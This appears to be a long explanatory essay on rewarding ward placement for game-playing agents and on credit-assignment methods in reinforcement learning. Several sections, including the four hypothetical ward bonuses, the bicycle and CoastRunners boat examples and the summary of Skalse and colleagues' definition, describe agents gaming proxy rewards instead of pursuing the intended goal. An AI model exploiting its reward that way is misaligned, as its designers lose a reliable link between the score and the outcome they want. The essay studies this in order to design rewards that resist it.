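Studies that use many statistics at once predict winners far more accurately. For the University of Limerick study *Deep learning techniques for identifying KPIs in League of Legends* (2025), Hojaji, McIlroy and colleagues trained neural networks on 154,000 matches and reached 97% accuracy. Losing few towers mattered most, followed by a high bounty level (the extra gold awarded for killing a successful player), destroying towers, taking little damage and killing dragons. None of these five measures vision. Hojaji and colleagues also found that higher-skilled players spend more time near the map's main objectives, and connected this with effective ward placement and control of vision.

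In *PandaSkill*, De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues (2025) included each player's wards placed per minute among 15 statistics from professional League of Legends matches. Their models predicted whether a player had won with about 91% accuracy. The most important statistic combined kills, assists and deaths, and wards were not among the other five they singled out. They also required that a higher ward count never lower the predicted chance of winning, so the models could not have learned that more wards might be a bad sign.

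Wards can matter despite their low place in these rankings, because they help a team win by leading to kills, saving towers and preventing deaths. A model that includes tower losses and deaths already accounts for most of what the wards achieved, so adding the ward count improves its predictions little. Including these later events can therefore hide the effect of wards, but comparing wards with wins alone can exaggerate it.

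### A comparison that would show the effect

A fairer comparison would control for everything that could have influenced the decision to plant a ward, and nothing that happened afterwards. An analyst could search recorded matches for pairs of moments with the same time on the clock, similar gold, the same towers standing, and heroes of similar strength in similar positions, where a player plants a ward in a certain spot in only one of the two. The analyst would then compare how the two matches continue.

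Estimates of each team's chance of winning could help score wards. *Smart kills and worthless deaths* (Maymin, 2020) describes a model that estimates this chance at every moment of a League of Legends match. Maymin counted a kill as "smart" only if it raised the estimate, and found that smart kills explained team performance much better than ordinary ones. Wards are harder to judge this way. A kill changes the match immediately, but planting a ward may not change the estimate at all if the model relies on simple facts such as gold and towers. The analyst would have to measure the change over a few minutes, then subtract the average change in similar moments without a ward, because other events would also affect the estimate.

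Even careful matching would miss some reasons for planting a ward, because match records don't contain a team's plans. If a team has already agreed to attack, its support may plant a ward on the way, and the plan may contribute more to the kill that follows than the ward does. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021), a study of updates to League of Legends, describes the underlying difficulty that nobody observes what would have happened in the same match under a different choice.

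An experimenter can come much closer with game-playing agents. They could save a match at minute 10, copy it many times, add a ward to half of the copies, and let the same agents play them all to the end. Because the copies would differ only in the ward, neither an earlier lead nor a secret plan could explain a difference in wins. Detecting a change of one percentage point in the chance of winning would still take about 39,000 matches in each half, as estimated earlier.

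The result would apply only to that ward, with those teammates and opponents. It would also leave out part of the deterrent effect, because opponents would have the same expectations about wards in both halves. To measure that part, the experimenter would have to train some teams with wards and some without, and give their opponents time to adapt to each.

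## What a reward for placing wards would teach

Designers without a good way to score warding could add a crude bonus to OpenAI's list of rewards and let the agents learn the details. The four bonuses below are thought experiments, with results worked out from the game's rules and arithmetic rather than from trained agents. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hero receives only his own rewards and loses 1 when he dies.

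### Four bonuses, worked out on paper

Suppose a hero gets 0.2 for every ward he plants. Five useless wards then offset a death penalty of 1. The easiest way to collect the bonus is to plant each ward where he stands as soon as he gets it. Say a trip to a useful place in the jungle costs the support 0.1 in missed gold, and a ward there adds 0.074 to his later rewards, as in the example of the core who escaped. The useful ward brings 0.2 + 0.074 − 0.1 = 0.174, while a ward at his own feet brings 0.2. Raising the bonus, even to 10 per ward, leaves this gap of 0.026 unchanged because both wards earn the bonus.

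The bonus would keep the agent from giving up on wards, and the game limits how much bonus it can collect. With about 22 wards in an average match, a support can earn at most 4.4, slightly less than the 5 for winning. But the support would have no ward in stock when one could save a teammate.

A bonus for newly revealed ground would draw the agent out of its base. If a full circle of new ground earns 0.2 and a partly blocked view earns proportionally less, the best places for wards are cliffs spaced far apart, where opponents look first. An agent that gets the whole bonus at once loses nothing if they destroy the ward a minute later. Designers could instead spread the bonus over the ward's six minutes, but the agent would then learn to place wards where nothing happens. A cliff ward that lasts one minute would earn 0.033, while a ward in a forgotten corner, with 60% of the view, would earn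 0.12 because nobody destroys it.

Tencent's agents already get a reward for bringing enemy heroes into view. Suppose an agent got 0.3 every time an enemy hero entered its ward's circle of vision. The best place for the ward would be beside a lane, where the same hero repeatedly walks in and out of the circle. Ten crossings would earn 3, as much as 500 gold, even if nobody acted on them. A reward of 0.01 for each second that an enemy is visible would remove the incentive to seek crossings, but it would give agents a reason to leave enemies alive. Keeping a hero in view for another two minutes would earn 1.2, which is what OpenAI's agents got for a kill worth 300 gold, before experience. Both versions also give nothing for a ward that shows an empty jungle, although that is what helps a cautious core most.

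The last candidate is a reward of 0.2 for each kill near a ward. A support could collect it by holding his ward until his team is already winning a fight, then placing it in the middle of the fight. At a horizon of 180 seconds, a kill five seconds later keeps 97% of its weight, so the bonus is worth 0.19 when he places the ward. A ward placed three minutes before the kill gets 0.07, and only if the kill happens. Designers could require the ward to have stood for a minute before the kill, but the support could then place it wherever fights usually break out. Like the WARDS score, this bonus also gives no credit for a death that a ward prevented. It is still the hardest of the four to abuse, because the team has to kill somebody, and kills usually help it win.

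A trained agent might never find these strategies, or the bonus might be too small to make them worthwhile. But agents in other settings have found very similar strategies.

### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, and random riding would almost never reach the goal, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

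Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a short row of positions and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at the end. Every move that doesn't reach the goal earns −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, so a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Together, the two steps earn 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough can collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

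OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same behaviour in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well players raced. Its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

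DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy. The targets did have that effect, but they came from the game's own scoring system rather than from OpenAI. That system suited human players because they generally want to finish the race. A reward for enemies entering a ward's circle has the same weakness as the targets in the lagoon, since the same event can earn it any number of times.

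### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Klassen's row of positions has a simple repair: subtract 3 for each move back. A step forward and a step back then cost 2 in total, as they did before the designer interfered. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

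F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The designer may choose any Φ at all. The theorem also has a converse. Any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.)

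The reason is that the extra rewards cancel when the agent adds them up. Over a match of T steps, their discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. The agent can't influence the first state. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the match, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Without this, the agent would have a reason to finish the match with many wards standing.

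Now let Φ be 0.2 for each standing ward. With steps of one minute and γ = 0.9, a ward that lasts six minutes brings the following extra rewards:

| Event | Extra reward | Weight | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support plants the ward | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = +0.18 | 1 | +0.180 |
| The ward stands, minutes 1 to 5 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 each minute | 0.90 down to 0.59 | −0.074 |
| The ward expires, minute 6 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.20 | 0.53 | −0.106 |
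| Total | | | 0 |

The support gets 0.18 for placing a ward, then loses the same amount, partly while the ward stands and partly when it goes. The total is exactly zero however long the ward lasts, so an opponent who destroys it early only makes the remaining loss come sooner. The support therefore gains nothing overall from placing wards at his own feet, and gains from a good ward only through what it does for the team.

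An untrained agent hasn't yet learned that the bonus will later be taken back. OpenAI's training method gave almost no weight to anything that happened more than ten seconds after an action unless the value function predicted it. At first, planting a ward would get a credit of almost 0.2, just like the fixed bonus. As the value function learned to expect the later deduction, the credit would shrink towards the ward's real worth. The theorem's bonus therefore works as a temporary encouragement. For agents that store one number for every action in every state, others have proved that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as starting those numbers at different values.

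The cancellation is easy to break by accident. OpenAI multiplied nearly all its rewards by a factor that shrinks during the match. If that factor were applied to the ward bonus, then ignoring the discount, the 0.2 for a ward planted at minute 10 would become 0.120, and the deduction at minute 16 would become 0.088. The support would keep 0.032 for each such ward, useful or not. Designers would have to leave the ward term out of the scaling.

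### The missing estimate

Unlike a fixed bonus, a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but it may not help much, depending on Φ. In Klassen's account of the theorem, the ideal Φ is the optimal value function. Φ(s) then equals the best return the agent can get from state s, so the shaped value of every state is zero and the agent only has to pick the move with the best immediate result.

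Ng and colleagues tested the idea on grids where a good potential was easy to guess. In one, the agent lost 1 for every step until it reached a goal in the opposite corner. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt made roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so an agent 16 squares away could expect to lose about 16 / 0.8 = 20, which made -20 a sensible potential for that square. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

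Nobody has a formula like this for wards. A potential of 0.2 per standing ward is the same at the riverbank as at the fountain, so it would encourage early wards everywhere, and the agent would still have to learn which ones matter. A designer would have to solve most of the problem to write a better Φ, which would be high for a ward on the enemy's route to the core and near zero for one that opponents are about to destroy. It would also depend on whether the core reacts to what he sees.

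The form of the bonus still matters when the estimate is poor. If designers used a flawed measure as the potential, such as the predicted WARDS score of every standing ward, an agent would gain nothing in the long run by exploiting the measure's flaws. A poor estimate could waste training time, perhaps a lot of it, but winning would remain the best goal wherever it was the best goal without the bonus.

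### When the whole team is learning

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers one agent in an unchanging environment, but in a match, four teammates and five opponents are learning too. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) noted in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that people were already using the method with several agents without checking whether the guarantee held, and extended the proofs to cover them.

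When several agents learn at once, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. It can still change which equilibrium the agents reach.

The core at the edge of the fog shows why this guarantee is weaker. If the team shares its rewards, hiding without wards is an equilibrium, because neither the support nor the core can improve the result alone. In a better equilibrium, the support wards the right spot and the core stays until an enemy appears. Shaping can't remove the worse equilibrium, but it might help the team leave it if the early encouragement keeps wards on the map long enough for the core to learn to use them.

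A fixed bonus of 0.2 would work better here if the support could place the ward only in the useful spot. The bonus more than covers the 0.1 he loses on the trip, so he would always go, and the core would soon learn to look. But he can also drop the ward at his feet and get the 0.2 without the trip. If he does that while the core keeps hiding, neither gains by changing alone, so the bonus creates a new way for the team to get stuck.

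The proofs require each agent's extra reward to have the potential-based form. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the earlier proofs also assumed that a state's potential stays the same throughout learning. Designers who retune potentials during learning would violate this assumption. If they raise a ward's potential from 0.2 to 0.3 while it is standing, the support gains 0.2 when the ward is placed and loses 0.3 when it disappears. The rewards cancel again if the designers also count the increase as a gain of 0.1 when they make it.

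*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested the method in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Its three shaping schemes encouraged habits such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on particular roles, and the shaped agents learned faster. But spacing is easier to judge than a ward, because anyone can see at once whether two players are too close together.

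### When a stand-in is open to abuse

Many designers will want a reward that does change behaviour, and they need to know how far a stand-in can differ from the real goal before it becomes dangerous. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

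J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, an agent can never lose true reward by gaining proxy reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, its reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair, because a policy with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. The fixed ward bonus fails in the same way, because five wards at the support's feet score more than one ward that saves the core.

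The robot has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. But if the agent can also act at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if at least one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

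A coin toss shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which of a team's policies is best and which is worst, and the team tosses a weighted coin before each match to choose between those two. Suppose also that a third policy does as well on the proxy as a coin that picks the best policy 60% of the time, but only as well on the true reward as a coin that picks it 40% of the time. A 50% coin then does worse than the third policy on the proxy and better on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To rule this out, both rewards must place every policy at the same point between the worst and the best. This argument needs policies that remember the toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory, and it still holds if they consider only policies that are close to optimal.

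Potential-based shaping passes the test because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The four ward bonuses fail it, and OpenAI's full list almost certainly does too, since it rewards gold and towers as well as victory. Yet OpenAI Five beat the world champions. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. An agent may never come across the policies on which the two rewards disagree. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In such cases the true reward often rises with the proxy for a while and then collapses, so early success does not reliably predict later success.

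*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later tried to define the danger more usefully. It starts from a stand-in reward that correlates with the true reward while agents follow some ordinary policy. Optimising the stand-in counts as hacking only if it earns less true reward than that policy. Ward counts fit this description quite well. Higher-ranked players generally place more wards, but the correlation would disappear if an agent dropped every ward at its feet. If the agent then won less often than those players, it would have hacked the count.

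The same shift can make a score learned from data unreliable. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that at any fixed error level the policy can still be very bad, mainly because an agent in training moves away from the situations in the data. A network trained to predict the scores of professionals' wards has few examples in its training data of wards placed to exploit its errors.

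### How experts choose the numbers

In practice, designers mostly guess at a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and guess again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, try this method for an hour.

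The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets hungry again whenever it stops eating, it can't eat while thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have encoded the task perfectly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants made the reward depend on thirst or otherwise shaped it.

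53% of them ended up with a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. Most of these faults appeared only when food and water were far apart. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for that reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

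Water, like a ward, is useful only because of what it lets the agent do next, but the participant rewarded it as though it were good in itself. Giving a support 0.2 per ward makes the same mistake. Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid designs to this habit. They found that 83% of participants talked about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

They also found that a reward function tuned to one training set-up can fail in another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward function scored about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. Since OpenAI lengthened its agents' horizon during training, a ward bonus that worked early on might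 have stopped working later.

Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of the fifteen discarded a function that scored 138,092 with a particular algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

These percentages come from one toy problem and an hour's work, so they may not apply to a team that spends months on a game. Experienced designers make similar mistakes, though. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

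### Watching, correcting and retuning

A designer could reply that the reward doesn't have to be right the first time, because someone can watch the agent, see what it is doing wrong and change the numbers. OpenAI said in its post about the boat that imperfect stand-ins often work well, and that a little human feedback might have stopped the circling. The agents for Dota 2 and Honor of Kings beat professionals with rewards that people chose by judgement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the policy it started from.

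The reply is convincing when the fault is easy to see, when designers have a separate measure of success, and when another attempt takes few resources. The fault is easy to see when a burning boat never finishes its race or a support drops every ward at his feet. But a support who wards the same popular cliffs in every match looks much like an ordinary player, and it might take an expert to notice that his wards rarely survive. OpenAI's team overlooked a penalty for reaching level 25 while its agents were beating amateurs.

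Dota 2 meets the second condition unusually well, because designers can count wins whatever they reward. Two of OpenAI's finished agents could play enough matches within an hour for designers to detect a difference of one percentage point in win rate. But training runs also differ by chance, so to compare two ward bonuses fairly, designers would have to train several agents with each. One training run, Rerun, took two months. Repeating such runs could be practical for fixing a glaring error, but hardly for choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 per ward.

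A simpler option is to use the bonus early in training and then remove it. The agents finish training on the original rewards, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best. The support still has a reason to place wards if the cores have learned to act on what the wards show. But if he has only learned to drop them at his feet, the habit earns him nothing once the bonus ends, and the team still has no useful wards.

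## Algorithms that trace late results back to early actions

Designers can also keep the true reward and change only how earlier actions get credit for it. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives an action more credit the closer in time it is to a reward, whether or not it helped cause the reward. An aimless step could therefore get more credit than the ward placed a minute before it. Several methods use better clues than closeness in time, such as a jump in a forecast or an event the agent later remembers.

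### Paying for changes in the forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a second network alongside the agent. It reads a match step by step and at each step predicts the total reward for the whole match, written ĝ. RUDDER then replaces the original rewards with the changes in this prediction:

new reward at step t = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

Suppose the only reward is 1 for winning and the prediction stands at 0.50 when the support sets out with a ward.

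| Event | Prediction afterwards | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| The support plants the ward | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| The ward reveals an attacker and the core leaves | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| The team wins | 1.00 | +0.40 |

The new rewards and the initial 0.50 add up to 1, the original reward for winning. If the team loses instead, the last reward is −0.60, but the support still gets 0.05 for the ward.

RUDDER adds a correction at the end of each match so that the total reward always equals the real result, even if the network predicts badly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same. Potential-based shaping has the same guarantee, but it leaves the original reward at the end of the match, so the agent still has to trace it back to earlier actions. With perfect predictions, RUDDER leaves nothing to trace back, because the forecast's errors average zero. Its later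 changes therefore also average zero, and the immediate reward contains all of an action's credit.

OpenAI Five also learned from changes in a prediction, but its value function was trained largely on its own later predictions, whereas RUDDER's network is trained on the actual total reward. The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which can store an event when it happens and use it much later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER could solve a task while the network's predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function. Consecutive predictions tend to share the same errors, which cancel when RUDDER subtracts one from the other.

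An LSTM can still give credit too late. A ward stays on the map for minutes, so the network could ignore the planting and take account of the ward only when an attacker appears. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. A ward shows up in these differences only when somebody plants it and when it disappears, so the network has to store the planting in memory.

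"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tests its method, RUDDER, on a task in which an agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. With the longest delay tested on every method, RUDDER needed about 1,000 to 1,200 attempts to learn the task. The best of nine variants of potential-based shaping needed about 36,000, and SARSA(λ), a standard method without shaping, needed 273,000. The longer delay made little difference to RUDDER, which needed 700 to 1,000 attempts with a delay of only six moves.

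The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games, and PPO alone in 23. RUDDER raised the score in Bowling from 56 to 192. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, it raised the score from 1,616 to 4,770, partly by rewarding the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. Surfacing resembles placing a ward in that its main benefit is preventing a death. But in Gopher the score fell from about 103,000 to 23,000, and in Hero it fell by half because RUDDER rewarded irrelevant events.

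A Dota 2 match would be harder because it is so long. For the Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues split play into 512-step pieces. When a piece ended before the game did, they used an ordinary value function to estimate the remaining reward. At OpenAI Five's pace, 512 steps last 68 seconds. A ward planted at minute 10 and an attack at minute 13 would fall into different pieces, so the ward's credit would again depend on the value function.

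The network also learns what predicts a win, which may differ from what causes one, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points out about RUDDER and related methods. If a team usually places a certain ward just before an attack, the forecast may rise because the ward signals the attack, even if the attack would have gone equally well without it.

Later methods divide the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share. If a hero made 20,000 decisions in a match, placing a ward would get 1/20,000 of the reward for a win, the same as an aimless step. Only a comparison of many matches would distinguish the two. Another method learns rewards for each step that add up to the return, and a version that needs less computation uses random samples of steps. A sample of 100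 of the hero's 20,000 decisions would have a 1 in 200 chance of including a given ward.

### Credit through memory

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, use the agent's own memory to find the actions that deserve credit. Their agent stores a compressed record of every step and searches these records when it predicts rewards or chooses actions. If a search at a late step t′ matches earlier records strongly enough, their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), adds part of the late prediction to the reward at each earlier step t:

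rₜ ← rₜ + α · w(t) · V(t′ + 1)

V is the value function, w(t) is how strongly the search matched the record of step t, and α sets how much value to send back. The extra reward arrives at the step the agent remembered, so the steps in between don't weaken it.

Hung and colleagues tested TVT on tasks that resemble warding more than most laboratory tasks. In one, the agent starts in a two-room maze with a coloured square somewhere on a wall, and earns no points for finding it. The agent then spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples worth 5 points each. Finally, it sees four squares and gets 10 points for choosing the one whose colour matches the square in the maze.

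When the apples were worth nothing, similar agents without TVT learned to look for the square if they hardly discounted later rewards. When each apple was worth 5 points, they all failed. The number of apples varied at random, so the reward from apples had a standard deviation of about 25 points and was unrelated to the agent's earlier search of the maze, while the right square was worth only 10. Hung and colleagues show that when the variation in such a reward is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update is inversely proportional to its variance. Rewards for gold and kills add the same kind of noise when an agent is learning to place wards, so a longer horizon may not be enough.

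The agent with TVT learned to search the maze and look at the square, even when Hung and colleagues doubled the apple phase to a minute. In a harder task, the agent had to touch each of three objects to learn whether it was good or bad, and this information mattered only after the apple phase. The agent with TVT usually touched all three, while the agent without it walked to the same corner each time and touched about one.

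TVT also worked when the best possible result was a smaller loss. An agent that picked up the right key early lost 1 point later, compared with 10 for the wrong key and 20 for no key. This is encouraging for rewarding wards that prevent deaths.

In all these tasks, though, the agent that gathers the information also uses it. TVT uses an agent's memory to credit that agent's own earlier actions, but when a support places a ward, a core benefits. To reward warding with TVT, designers would have to use the core's memories to credit the support.

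The core may also not need to remember who planted the ward, since he can run as soon as an attacker appears on the map. In another of Hung and colleagues' tasks, the agent picked up a key and later used it to open a door. It didn't need its memory to walk to the door, but it recalled the key to predict whether it would get the reward behind the door, and that was enough for TVT to reward picking up the key. An agent like OpenAI Five, which has the wards among its inputs, might not need to recall the planting even to predict its reward.

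TVT also doesn't remove the chicken-and-egg problem. Its agent first came across the square by chance, then learned to use what it had seen, and only then learned to look for it. That works in a two-room maze, but an agent is much less likely to place a useful ward in the enemy jungle by chance. TVT can reward the wrong moment if the agent recalls something irrelevant. On a set of tasks that didn't need long-term credit, the agent mostly did as well with TVT as without it, and did slightly worse on one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that TVT, unlike RUDDER, doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

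### Probabilities in hindsight

A value function predicts what an action will lead to, whereas *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) works backward from later events. It trains a network to estimate h, the probability that the agent took a certain action given what happened later, and divides h by π, the probability of that action under the policy. A ratio above 1 means the action made the later event more likely. If the ratio is exactly 1, the action made no difference, and the reward for that event drops out of the action's advantage.

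Suppose a support plants a ward in 1% of similar situations. Without it the core dies in 20% of cases, and with it he never does. Across all matches he dies in 19.8%. None of these deaths follows a ward, so h for the ward is 0 and so is the ratio. For the other actions taken together, the ratio is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. If a death costs 1 and nothing else matters, the estimated returns are:

ward: −0.198 × 0 = 0

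any other action: −0.198 × 1.01 = −0.2

With this method, a match in which nobody placed a ward and the core was destroyed counts in favour of placing one. This makes the method attractive for rare actions, because an agent trained the ordinary way learns about a ward only when somebody places one.

But the network still has to learn that deaths don't follow wards, and 1,000 matches would contain only about ten wards. If wards were useless, about two of the ten cores would die on average, but there would be an 11% chance that none did, so ten wards are weak evidence.

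The version that uses the whole later state has a further problem. If the ward is still standing, the state shows that somebody planted it. The ratio is then 1 / 0.01 = 100 in matches with the ward and 0 in the others, even for gold unrelated to the ward. The estimates are right on average but vary enormously. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* describes a successor, COCOA, that uses the rewarding event instead of the whole state. Gold from an ordinary creature would then have a ratio close to 1.

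Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the total return. If a ward raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the support planted it in 1.02% of the won matches, compared with 1% of all matches. The ward gets 1 − 1 / 1.02, or about 2%, of the credit for a win. The network would have to distinguish 1.02% from 1%, which again requires tens of thousands of matches.

Their experiments used tiny problems. In one, the agent's first choice determined whether it got +1 or −1 at the end of a short chain of states that looked alike and gave random rewards. The version that used later states coped best with the random rewards, while the version that used the return did about as well as a standard method. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning the probabilities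 from limited data as an open question.

### Skill and luck

A player can place a good ward and still lose because the opponents are much stronger. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays badly in a football match with strangers but wins because her partner Megan is excellent. Ordinary training makes Alice's mistakes more likely because her team won. The paper's method subtracts a predicted result from the actual one, and the prediction takes into account information that became available later, such as Megan's skill. Megan made a win very likely, so the prediction is close to the actual result and Alice's mistakes get hardly any credit.

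Suppose a support places a good ward against opponents whose strength he can't know, and his team loses. If the team's predicted chance of winning was 50%, the ward gets an advantage of −0.5. If the rest of the match shows that the team had only a 10% chance, the advantage is −0.1, so the ward still gets some blame for the defeat, but far less.

If such information sorted all matches into those the team had a 90% chance of winning and those it had a 10% chance of winning, and the ward still added one percentage point, each half of the earlier experiment would need about 14,000 matches instead of about 39,000.

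Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average update stays correct as long as the added information is independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew when it acted. This condition is easy to break with a ward. If the prediction uses the fact that the core survived, it already includes the ward's benefit, and the ward gets no credit. The same happens if the prediction uses the fact that no attack came and the attackers stayed away because they suspected a ward. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train their network to leave out anything that reveals the agent's action. They report better performance on test problems with outside noise, long-term effects and several tasks mixed together.

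### Which teammate helped

A difference reward gives each player the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that player's action. The subtracted result doesn't depend on what the player did, so subtracting it can remove noise without changing which action is best.

In the example of the core at the edge of the fog, a team with a ward and a core who acts on it averages 0.8. Without the ward, the same core averages −0.4, so the support's difference reward is 1.2, less 0.1 for the trip. If the core went back to always retreating, the team would average 0, so his difference reward for using the ward is 0.8. The two rewards add up to more than the team gained because the gain requires both the ward and a core who acts on it. But while the core still always retreats, the ward changes nothing and the support gets −0.1, so difference rewards don't get the team out of its original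 deadlock.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, do add up to the team's gain. Each contribution's value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive. The ward adds 0 if it comes before the core's new habit and 1.2 if it comes after, for an average of 0.6. The habit lowers the result by 0.4 if it comes first and raises it by 0.8 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the same principle to the steps of a task. A team's 22 wards have about 10²¹ possible orders, so any method for full matches would have to use a sample of them.

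Difference rewards also require a result that nobody observed. Playing on from copies of the match with and without the ward would give an estimate, but only from a great many copies. COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), estimates the missing result with a network. During training, this network sees the full state of the game and predicts the return for any combination of the team's actions. For each agent, COMA subtracts the average prediction over that agent's possible actions while keeping the teammates' actions fixed:

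Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) · Q(s, u with u′ᵢ in place of uᵢ)

Here u is the combination of actions the team chose, Q is its predicted return, and the sum runs over every action agent i could have taken. Suppose a support plants a ward half the time, and the network predicts 0 with a ward and −0.2 without one. The average is −0.1, so planting the ward gets an advantage of 0.1. A core who is hitting a creature at that moment gets none of this credit if his choice makes no difference to the prediction.

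Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles with three to five units per side and a separate agent for each unit. On average, it did better than the other methods of its kind that they tried. Units in these battles mostly need to coordinate simultaneous actions. But a core uses a ward minutes after the support plants it, so the network has to estimate the ward's long-term value accurately before COMA can give the support his share of the credit.

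### Bonuses for novelty and information

All these methods work only if the agent sometimes places a useful ward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find, agents trained by Arjona-Medina and colleagues scored 0 with and without RUDDER because there was no reward to redistribute. Exploration bonuses address this by rewarding the agent for trying unfamiliar things.

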